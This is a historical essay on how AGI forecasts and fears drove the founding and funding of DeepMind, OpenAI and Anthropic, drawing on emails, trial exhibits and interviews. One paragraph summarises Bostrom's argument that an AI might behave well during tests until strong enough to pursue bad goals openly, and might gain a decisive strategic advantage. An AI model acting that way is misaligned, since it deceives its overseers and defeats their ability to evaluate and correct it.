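DeepMind's first important result, published in a December 2013 paper, was a program that learned to play seven video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The program received only the images on the screen, the score and the set of possible moves, with no information about the rules or what the objects on the screen were.

It used a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward the program expects if it makes move a in situation s. After each move, it sees the reward r and the new situation s′, and calculates a better estimate:

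target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the value of the best move a′ available in the new situation. The number γ is slightly less than one and makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point scored a hundred moves from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now. The program adjusts Q(s, a) towards the target. Over millions of moves, the values of earlier moves come to reflect the rewards they led to.

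No table could hold a value for every possible screen, so a neural network estimated Q from the last four images. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with Q-learning had often been unstable, partly because successive images in a game are nearly identical and the network adjusts too much to whatever has just happened. DeepMind's program stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. This was a simple version of the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described at the Summit three years earlier.

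Using the same design and settings for every game, the program outperformed all previous learning methods on six of the seven and beat an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far worse than the human at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which require planning over longer periods.

The program was also a small version of the design Legg had forecast in 2009. It combined a neural network with learning from reward, and it could learn several different tasks. In this respect, Legg's forecast had provided a research plan as well as a date.

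### The sale to Google

Metz and colleagues write that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, so the published paper cannot have started Google's interest. They also write that a demonstration of the Atari program had attracted Larry Page, Google's co-founder. According to Isaacson, Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after his lunch with Hassabis. If this alerted Page, Musk's investment, which he made to keep watch on AGI, unintentionally helped one of the richest technology firms in the world acquire the company.

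Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, and accounts differ on why he sold it to Google. Metz and colleagues point to the market for researchers. In late 2012 Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after an auction that DeepMind had quickly dropped out of, and Hassabis concluded that he had no choice but to sell. Hodson maintains that he did have a choice, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to design games to pay for its research. The *Book review* emphasises that Hassabis disliked fundraising and that DeepMind was increasingly short of money. It adds that he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

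That last reason follows from the forecast, since with a rich owner DeepMind would not have to wait for computing to get cheaper. Google could offer more computing power than any start-up could afford, and more than Musk, who tried to buy DeepMind himself. When Musk heard about Google's plans at the end of 2013, he and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop them. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". According to Mallaby, Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power.

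Facebook offered the founders more than Google did, but they turned it down. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg would not accept two conditions the founders had set: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee its AGI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis listened to Zuckerberg enthuse about AI over dinner at Zuckerberg's house. Hassabis then gave him what was in effect a version of Legg's hiring test, mentioning augmented reality and 3D printing, and found him just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg did not see why AI was different.

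Google accepted the conditions and announced the purchase in January 2014. According to one of Hodson's sources, the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. The source considered this solid legal protection. The board met once, in August 2015, according to ABS News Service. Legg's plan for safe AGI had relied on someone stepping in once a project made serious progress, and this board was the closest DeepMind had to that.

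Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind vary widely. LittleSis gives more than $400 million, Business Insider more than $500 million, Hodson $600 million, and Metz and colleagues $650 million. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google paid £400 million, which he converted to $658 million. The two lowest figures are minimums, so they are consistent with his, and the lowest may originally have been in pounds.

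Some people in London complained that Britain had sold its best AI company too cheaply. Mallaby replies that Google put close to $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the next ten years. That is more than twenty times the $450 million that the worried LessWrong reader imagined for thirty AGI companies over the same period.

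## OpenAI and Anthropic: warnings as a reason to build, 2014 to 2021

Hassabis and Legg had used a forecast to raise money for DeepMind when hardly anyone else wanted to start an AGI project. In January 2014 Google, one of the world's richest companies, bought DeepMind, by then the leading AGI laboratory, and people who feared AGI now knew which company might build it first. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 largely because they did not want Google to win. In 2021 a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI to build AGI safely.

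### From hope to fear

In February 2014 Sam Altman, who was about to become president of the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote a short blog post called "AI". He thought that AGI would probably not work, but that if it did it would be the biggest development in technology ever. Readers on the discussion site frontpage picked out hopeful passages. In the best outcome Altman could think of, computers "get really good at doing" and humans "get really good at thinking". He wondered whether people should want conscious machines, but he gave no date and no warning of extinction. A year later he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

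Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out between those two posts, in the summer of 2014. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had taken part in the Extropians list in the 1990s, and he gave academic form to arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making online for a decade. Like Yudkowsky, he held that greater intelligence does not give a machine better goals, and like Omohundro, he expected most goals to lead it to protect itself and gather resources. He warned that a weak machine with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly, so tests of early systems could mislead their makers. A project that got far enough ahead of its rivals might also gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.

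Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could leave a reader afraid that nobody would control the first superintelligence, or that the wrong person would. Most of the book is about the first fear, but OpenAI's founders wrote to one another mostly about the second.

The book was cautious about dates. Bostrom relied on surveys he had run with Vincent Müller, which asked researchers when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summed up the result as a substantial probability within 10 to 40 years. Many AI researchers were not persuaded of the danger. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer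 problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI people were "summoning the demon". Musk's fear predated the book. He had bought a stake in DeepMind two years earlier to keep watch on it, and had already tried to stop Google from buying the company. The book gave him a respectable argument to cite. It probably affected Altman more, since his public views changed so much in the months after it appeared.

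### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found the year before, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Its group photograph shows many of the people in this history, including Vinge, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and both founders of Vicarious. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had come to Google with Geoffrey Hinton, was also there. By the end of the year he was OpenAI's research director.

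The participants produced an open letter urging research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. It gave no date for AGI and did not call for a slowdown, which helps explain why so many people, including DeepMind's founders, signed it. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research. The participants could agree that AGI might be dangerous while disagreeing about when it would come. Tegmark later reported that when the organisers polled the AI researchers present, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, though some guessed it was centuries away.

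DeepMind was a partner at this meeting, but the cooperative mood did not last, even among the guests. Within the year, Musk and Sutskever had helped start a competitor to DeepMind.

### Altman's two posts

Altman's *Technology predictions* lists famous failed forecasts by experts, such as Lord Kelvin's on X-rays. The last item is the opinion that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015. He explained why he disagreed in two longer posts on the same blog early that year, both called "Machine intelligence".

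In the first post, Altman followed Bostrom closely and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He compared the danger to hand-washing, which kills bacteria although people bear them no ill will. He gave no date, writing that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether such a machine was "ten or one hundred years away". But he borrowed the shape of Kurzweil's curve, describing progress as a double exponential that could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

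In a footnote, Altman told readers how to make their own estimate. He assumed 100 trillion connections in a brain, each carrying about five signals a second, and asked when a computer would be able to simulate that. He left the multiplication to the reader. It gives 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, which is between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 could already do nearly seventy times as many operations a second, but simulating one signal may take many operations, so the method could not settle whether the hardware was ready. In the same footnote, Altman said that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected. One of his examples was software that beat humans at video games it had never seen before. This was DeepMind's Atari program, though he did not name the company.

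Altman's second post called for governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Regulators would watch for groups making progress, and beyond a certain point developers would have to work on computers cut off from any network and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he wanted plenty of research money for groups that complied. The plan depended on having well-intentioned developers to support, and Altman was soon trying to recruit some.

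At the end of his warning, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts before he published it. He gave Dario Amodei a special mention and also named Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was then still running MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Altman had no AI company to promote at the time.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

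Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993, when he wrote that a ban on automation would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge did not name a rival, but Altman named Google. His email gives no date and does not explain what Google would do wrong.

By 24 June Altman had a plan for a laboratory that would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", treating safety as a first-class requirement. A foundation would own the technology, and Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

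In the June email, Altman also mentions a letter calling for regulation, which he had evidently discussed with Musk. Altman had published his case for regulation three or four months earlier, but he now thought it best to wait until the laboratory was running before releasing the letter.

These messages are private and date from the time, so they are better evidence than anyone's recollection. But the first is also a pitch. Altman was writing to Musk, a very rich man who had publicly warned about AI and had lost DeepMind to Google, so an appeal to beat Google was likely to please him. The two blog posts show that Altman feared AI before he needed Musk's money. He doesn't criticize Google in them, so the evidence that he distrusted the company is much weaker.

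Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the exhibits from the 2026 trial, including Musk's letters. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He said he would give it time that his other companies needed, because if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". A year earlier, he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that he expected a risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most.

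The exhibits also show that safety in the plans meant controlling what left the laboratory. In October Altman suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the directors to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Neither measure would help if the machine itself escaped control, which was the danger in Bostrom's book and in Altman's first post.

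### The launch

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, had a figure of $100 million in mind until Musk told him that this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others did not. The donors named in the announcement included Thiel, who had funded DeepMind's first round five years earlier.

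The announcement said that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and that when it did, a leading research institution should be ready to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It also warned that such AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly. It did not mention DeepMind.

On the morning of the launch, Altman privately told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The warning now helped OpenAI attract people who cared about the mission and keep them when someone offered more money, as Legg's conversations about timelines had done for DeepMind.

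Altman described OpenAI's public philosophy in an interview at the launch, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*. He wanted AI to be freely available to everyone and not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". A week later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become well known on LessWrong, attacked this idea in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He compared it to elites preventing a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for building a bomb, which would explode on the workbench unless its maker got everything right. He argued that if AI is hard to control and improves suddenly, giving it to everyone guarantees that the least careful person has it, so OpenAI's plan to prevent a monopoly would increase the danger of an accident.

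Someone whose name the court redacted sent this essay to Musk in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from the finished product, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was, he said, the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." So three weeks after the launch, two of the founders privately accepted much of Alexander's objection and treated openness partly as a way to hire.

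### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he helped to found, and the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI existed because of an insult from Larry Page. Musk said that when he told Page he was worried about AI, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. According to Musk's account in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived.

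The dates show that this account is too simple. Metz and colleagues place the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. Musk and Page may well have had the same argument many times, and Musk may remember one occasion as decisive. The quarrel explains why Musk distrusted Google, but it was Altman who suggested building something, and his emails do not mention Page.

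Altman gave a related reason. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "part of the reason" for starting OpenAI was the founders' belief that no one person should control AGI. According to pretrial evidence reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he and Musk agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. Both men had an interest in describing the founding this way, because Musk needed to show that OpenAI had begun as a safety charity and Altman needed to show that he had been right to refuse Musk control of it.

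According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whose account was right.

### How dates came back

The founders' 2015 emails give no date for AGI, but forecasts of when it would arrive soon affected how much OpenAI spent. In February 2016 Musk put the chance that DeepMind would create "a deep mind" within two or three years at more than 10 percent and perhaps less than 50. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large clusters of computers mattered less than talented people.

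By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind about the computers. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and it improved as the experiments got bigger. In June he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. In July he sent Musk and Brockman a forecast:

- Hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for four or five years.
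- Within three years, AI would win programming competitions, prove a long-standing theorem and solve robotics completely.
- In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm.
- Researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years.

This puts AGI at about 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. Computing power that grows tenfold every year doubles every 3.6 months, more than three times as fast as on Kurzweil's curve, and grows 10,000-fold in four years. The predictions for 2020 were far too optimistic, but the forecast was very effective as an argument for raising money. Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, and he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible.

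A charity could not easily raise such sums. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly an eighth of the $1 billion it had announced. Musk had begun to doubt the structure by December 2016, when he wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, because "sense of urgency is not as high". That email is better evidence of his views at the time than his testimony at the trial, where, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that preventing AI from "killing us all" required keeping it away from people who wanted to profit from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company,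 xAI, is a for-profit.

In 2017 the founders agreed to create a for-profit company and then fell out over who would run it. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, they said, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator himself. Musk stopped his donations. In January 2018 he declared OpenAI "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month. Fear of a rich competitor had led the founders to start a charity, and four years later it helped persuade them that a charity could not compete. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, according to a timeline it published to defend itself (OpenAI, 2024).

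### Yudkowsky's readers

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky did not found it, fund it or work there, and he has since described its launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

His influence could only have come through people who had read him. Before OpenAI, Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, where he took part in a reading group on LessWrong. Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, was another reader of Altman's drafts. Bostrom had taken many of his arguments from the same circle, and Musk and Altman both read Bostrom. These links show that the founders knew the arguments, but they are weaker evidence of why they started the company, because by 2015 anyone in Silicon Valley interested in AGI had probably met LessWrong readers.

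In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board to influence its approach to safety. In 2012 he had explained at length why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's grant and Musk's donations together make up about half of what the nonprofit raised, so donors who worried about AI risk were paying for a large part of its capability work. Later in 2017 Altman reportedly said that the move towards profit had "irked" Karnofsky, who might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This account is third-hand. It comes from an exhibit that Field describes, a note to Musk in which Shivon Zilis, an aide, relayed what Altman had told her.

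### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had helped Altman with his posts in 2015, joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. At the end of 2020 he left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early in 2021. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among the founders. They included the physicist Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, and Dario's sister Daniela, who had been in charge of safety and policy.

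Amodei has since explained the split in interviews. The group believed that language models would keep getting better as their builders put in more computing power, with no obvious limit. They also believed that scale alone would not give the models good values, so safety had to be part of the work from the beginning. The founders were not confident that OpenAI's leaders took this need for safety work as seriously as they did. Amodei has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019. He says it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to carry out your own with people you trust.

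The first belief came from experiments that several of the founders had run themselves. In January 2020 Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI published measurements of how a language model's error falls as its training grows. The error, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next word. With computing power C used efficiently, they found that

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 percent. A thousand times as much reduces it by 29 percent. Each gain is small, but the line stayed straight over many orders of magnitude, and later that year OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model with a lower error could do tasks it had not been trained to do. Kurzweil's curve predicted how much computing power people would be able to buy. This new kind of forecast predicted how much that power would reduce a model's error,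 with no mention of AGI and no date.

Someone who accepted both beliefs could have stayed to argue, worked on safety at a university, or campaigned for regulation. Anthropic's founders believed that the important safety problems would appear only in the largest models, so they had to build such models to study those problems. They also hoped that a careful company at the front of the field could lead the others to adopt better practices. The objection, which LessWrong readers had raised about Vicarious in 2012, is that another well-funded competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Anthropic's plan requires its good influence on the other laboratories to outweigh this pressure, and in 2021 nobody could measure either.

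Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021. It had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, whom the Singularity Institute's arguments had converted more than ten years earlier. The announcement named four other investors:

- Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with the dangers of new technology
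- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google
- James McClave, a private investor

Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in, so the exact share is unknown, but the lead investor and at least two of the other four had come to the field because they worried about its risks. In the next, much larger round, in April 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates supplied about $500 million of the $580 million. That alone was 71 percent of everything Anthropic had raised by then. Bankman-Fried said he had gone into business to give money to causes such as preventing human extinction. Tallinn's donations had helped keep a small nonprofit going in 2010, and by 2021 people who shared his beliefs could finance an AGI company almost on their own.

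### Was each laboratory founded to be safer than the last?

In Mallaby's account, the founders of each laboratory meant it to be safer than the one before. Hassabis and Legg wanted to reach superintelligence with a careful group of scientists. Musk and Altman distrusted Google's control of that group, and the Amodeis and their colleagues distrusted Altman. This account accurately describes what the founders said, and in OpenAI's case their private emails match their public statements.

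The three laboratories, however, had different ideas of safety, rather than successive improvements on a shared one. Hassabis imagined a secluded research centre. OpenAI's founders considered seclusion the danger and promised to spread AI as widely as possible. Anthropic's founders returned to a small group that kept its strongest work to itself, and did more research on how to steer and understand models. By both Hassabis's and Alexander's standards, the early OpenAI was less safe than DeepMind.

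Money explains little about the founding of OpenAI. Brockman's notes from February 2016 give the founding team's salary as $275,000 plus some YC stock. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the team about $1.25 million a year. People who mainly wanted to be rich would have gone to Facebook. Commercial motives are easier to find later. Willison (2026) reproduces an email from October 2022 in which Altman proposed giving away a small language model, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Even this email is ambiguous, because a founder who fears careless competitors and one who fears losing customers would both want fewer new companies. Anthropic started when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so its founders and investors had an existing business to look at, which nobody had in 2015.

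Ambition fits the evidence better. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the founders had been excited to "make our mark on history". A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* argued that Musk would have found another fault if Page had been more careful, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else. The commenter predicted that such people would seldom join somebody else's project to improve it. Musk's conduct in 2017 supports this view, since he demanded control of a company he had helped start so that nobody would have such control. Another reader found Musk's fear of Hassabis strange because Hassabis's values seem ordinary.

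Musk's rivalry with Page and Hassabis is hard to separate from his fear of AI, because he had argued with both men about the end of humanity. Losing a friend and a takeover bid over that question gave him both personal and principled reasons to compete. Altman, who proposed the laboratory, had no comparable quarrel.

The strongest rival explanation is the run of results in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, that began in 2012. That year Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with such a network. Google and Facebook then built large AI laboratories without any fear of extinction, and Altman's footnote shows that the new results had impressed him too. Yudkowsky had published warnings since about 2001, but for more than ten years they led nobody to found a laboratory on OpenAI's scale. The deep learning results explain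 why OpenAI was founded in 2015 and why there were researchers worth hiring, but not why a group of highly paid people would start a charity to stop one company from winning, or why donors like Open Philanthropy would pay for it.

### Dates and dangers

| | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for AGI at the founding | 2030, in its mission statement | None | None |
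| Whose AGI the founders feared | No particular rival's | Google's | OpenAI's, among others |
| Early backers moved by AI risk | Musk and Tallinn, after the first round | Musk, and Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

DeepMind's founders needed a date for when chips would be powerful enough, which also gave investors some reason to wait. Altman's argument to Musk would be the same whether AGI was ten or thirty years away, provided it was near enough for a laboratory started in 2015 to matter. Few people would found a company out of fear of something they expected in 2200, so earlier forecasts may have helped because readers of Kurzweil and Bostrom had grown used to thinking of AGI as an event of this century.

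Even if Altman had seen no danger in AGI, he could still have wanted to build it, perhaps because of the hopes in his 2014 post. But he would have had no principled reason to want someone other than Google to build it, and he would have lost his best argument for getting money from Musk. The danger was also why the founders made OpenAI a nonprofit, and it accounted for much of OpenAI's appeal to recruits. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive mattered later, when the founders used Sutskever's to work out how much computing power they needed and how soon.

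Altman's plan depended more on the claim that nobody can stop AGI than on any claim about its date or dangers. Someone who fears AGI has good reason to campaign for governments to prevent it, unless they think prevention is impossible and the only choice left is who builds it. Altman made the claim in two sentences of his email of 25 May and offered no evidence. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

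## Other researchers and investors who name the forecasts

Much of the evidence that forecasts drew people into the field concerns Shane Legg, who took his forecast date from Kurzweil, and Peter Thiel, who met DeepMind's founders through the Singularity Summit. If forecasts also influenced others, those people should mention them when explaining their decisions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, both say they read Kurzweil when they were young. Masayoshi Son, one of the largest investors in the field, has said he was raising money because the singularity was coming.

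### Schulman and Amodei

In the podcast interview *Manifold Episode #16*, Hsu (2019) asked Schulman how he got interested in AI. Schulman said he started with BattleBots, a television show in which home-made robots fight each other, then in high school read a textbook on AI and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He found Kurzweil's book "pretty persuasive" and said it "had a big effect on my thinking going forward". He said this three years before ChatGPT, when naming Kurzweil did little to help a researcher's reputation.

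Schulman then studied physics at the California Institute of Technology and started a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley. He was fairly sure he would stay in neuroscience, but he moved to computer science after a trial period in Pieter Abbeel's robotics laboratory, which he had chosen "on a whim". As he finished his doctorate, he considered joining a research laboratory or starting a robotics company. He heard about OpenAI from friends and from early meetings on AI safety. He co-founded it in December 2015 and, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the university, led the team that developed ChatGPT.

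The book probably left him willing to take AGI seriously when somebody offered him a job building it. Few researchers were willing to in 2015. It probably didn't settle his career, since he was heading for neuroscience until he changed direction on a whim. He told Hsu that OpenAI's staff were not ashamed to say they were working on AGI. The company occasionally surveyed them on when AGI would arrive, and he was pretty sure the median answer was less than 50 years away.

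In September 2023, Amodei said that near the end of his undergraduate degree he had looked closely at Moore's law, read Kurzweil, and felt that AI "was really going to go somewhere" (Amodei and Midha, 2023, *Improving AI*). But he didn't know how to work on it, and the AI methods then in fashion didn't excite him. He chose neuroscience because a brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study.

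His sister Daniela told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that he first became interested in AI after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The dates fit, since the book came out in September 2005 and he graduated in 2006. She has probably heard him tell the story, though, so her account is not fully independent.

Amodei then spent about eight years outside AI, some of them dissecting salamanders' eyes at Princeton. Around 2012 he saw what neural networks were doing in computer vision and thought, "Wow, this really works." In 2014 he joined the AI group at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Kurzweil's curve had been as good a reason to switch in 2006 as in 2014, so the computer vision results must explain the timing. The book may explain why a physicist started to study intelligence at all, though he told Big Technology that in high school he had already wanted to discover "fundamental scientific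 truth".

Both men went from physics to neuroscience and then to machine learning. Kurzweil had predicted that AGI software would come from learning how the brain works, which gave readers who believed him a reason to study brains. But neither man gives this as his reason, and Hassabis also studied neuroscience on his way to AGI without crediting Kurzweil.

Amodei does not seem to have adopted Kurzweil's confidence about the future. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, quotes him as saying that AGI would definitely come eventually, but that nobody knew whether a machine would "rocket past human level". He also didn't think anyone knew what they were talking about when it came to how quickly AGI would then transform society. He seems to have taken from Kurzweil the belief that AI was worth watching but, unlike Legg, no date.

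### Son's hurry

At a trade fair in Barcelona in February 2017, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted the singularity by 2047, two years after Kurzweil's date. Newstalk's *The singularity is coming, says SoftBank CEO* (2017) quotes him as saying that this was why he was "in a hurry – to aggregate the cash, to invest". He said this while he was raising the money, so his statement does not depend on memory.

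The cash was for the Vision Fund, a $100 billion fund for technology companies that Son had announced the previous October. By May 2017, the fund had more than $93 billion in commitments. *Softbank Investment Strategy* (2018), which reproduces the company's description, says that SoftBank set up the fund to seize the opportunities the singularity would create. In June 2017, according to SoftBank's *The 37th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2017), Son told shareholders about the company's mission in "the coming age of Singularity".

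These were also sales pitches. Son spoke in Barcelona three months before the fund's first major closing, when he had reason to make investors feel that time was short. According to VentureBeat (2017), he also used the singularity to explain deals as different as SoftBank's $31 billion purchase of the chip designer ARM and its $1 billion investment in OneWeb, a satellite internet company that would go bankrupt in 2020.

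The fund put billions into the taxi company Uber and the office-rental company WeWork. It also held a stake of nearly 5 percent in Nvidia, whose chips train most neural networks, but sold it in early 2019, well before the AI boom made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. That year OpenAI was looking for a rich backer and found Microsoft. An investor who was really basing decisions on the singularity would probably have kept the Nvidia shares and might have approached OpenAI.

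SoftBank first bought shares in OpenAI in 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. It paid another $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), SoftBank announced another $30 billion, to bring its total to $64.6 billion for about 13 percent of the company. That total is nearly 29,000 times what Thiel and his firm put into DeepMind's first round. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion of the $64.6 billion on 1 October 2026 with money from a bond sale, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

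Son's belief may help explain why SoftBank was willing to borrow so heavily for a single company. He had stated it eight years before the purchase, so he at least did not invent it to justify the deal. But his belief can't explain why OpenAI was able to raise money, because by 2025 OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and investors with no interest in the singularity wanted to buy its shares.

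### Kurzweil at Google

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on language understanding. Kurzweil says that he had asked Page to invest in a company based on his next book, and that Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. Google had also helped fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded in 2008 with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

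Page evidently thought well of Kurzweil, but that does not show that Kurzweil's forecasts turned Google towards AI. Page's father was a computer scientist who worked on AI, and in 2000 Page was already saying that AI would be the ultimate version of Google. Google Brain, the company's main neural network group, began in 2011, and Google was already trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, so Kurzweil's hiring came too late to cause either. His earlier books might have influenced Page, but establishing that would take a statement from Page.

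Public praise for Kurzweil is weak evidence too. On the cover of Kurzweil's 2024 book, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman writes that few people have "shaped how the world thinks about AI" as Kurzweil has, but he doesn't say that Kurzweil shaped Suleyman's own decisions.

On the same cover, Diamandis praises Kurzweil's "accurate projections". But Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. The curve he published in 2005 implied an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023, which was about twenty times too high. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

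### People who name something else

The researchers who made neural networks work give quite different accounts of how they started. Geoffrey Hinton has often traced his interest to a school friend in the 1960s, who told him that the brain might store memories the way a hologram stores an image, spread over the whole surface. Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, names the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he saw as a boy, and a printed debate about how children learn language, which introduced him to the perceptron, an early learning machine. Good, whose 1965 paper described the intelligence explosion, had advised the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, so LeCun did encounter a little of the singularity tradition through fiction.

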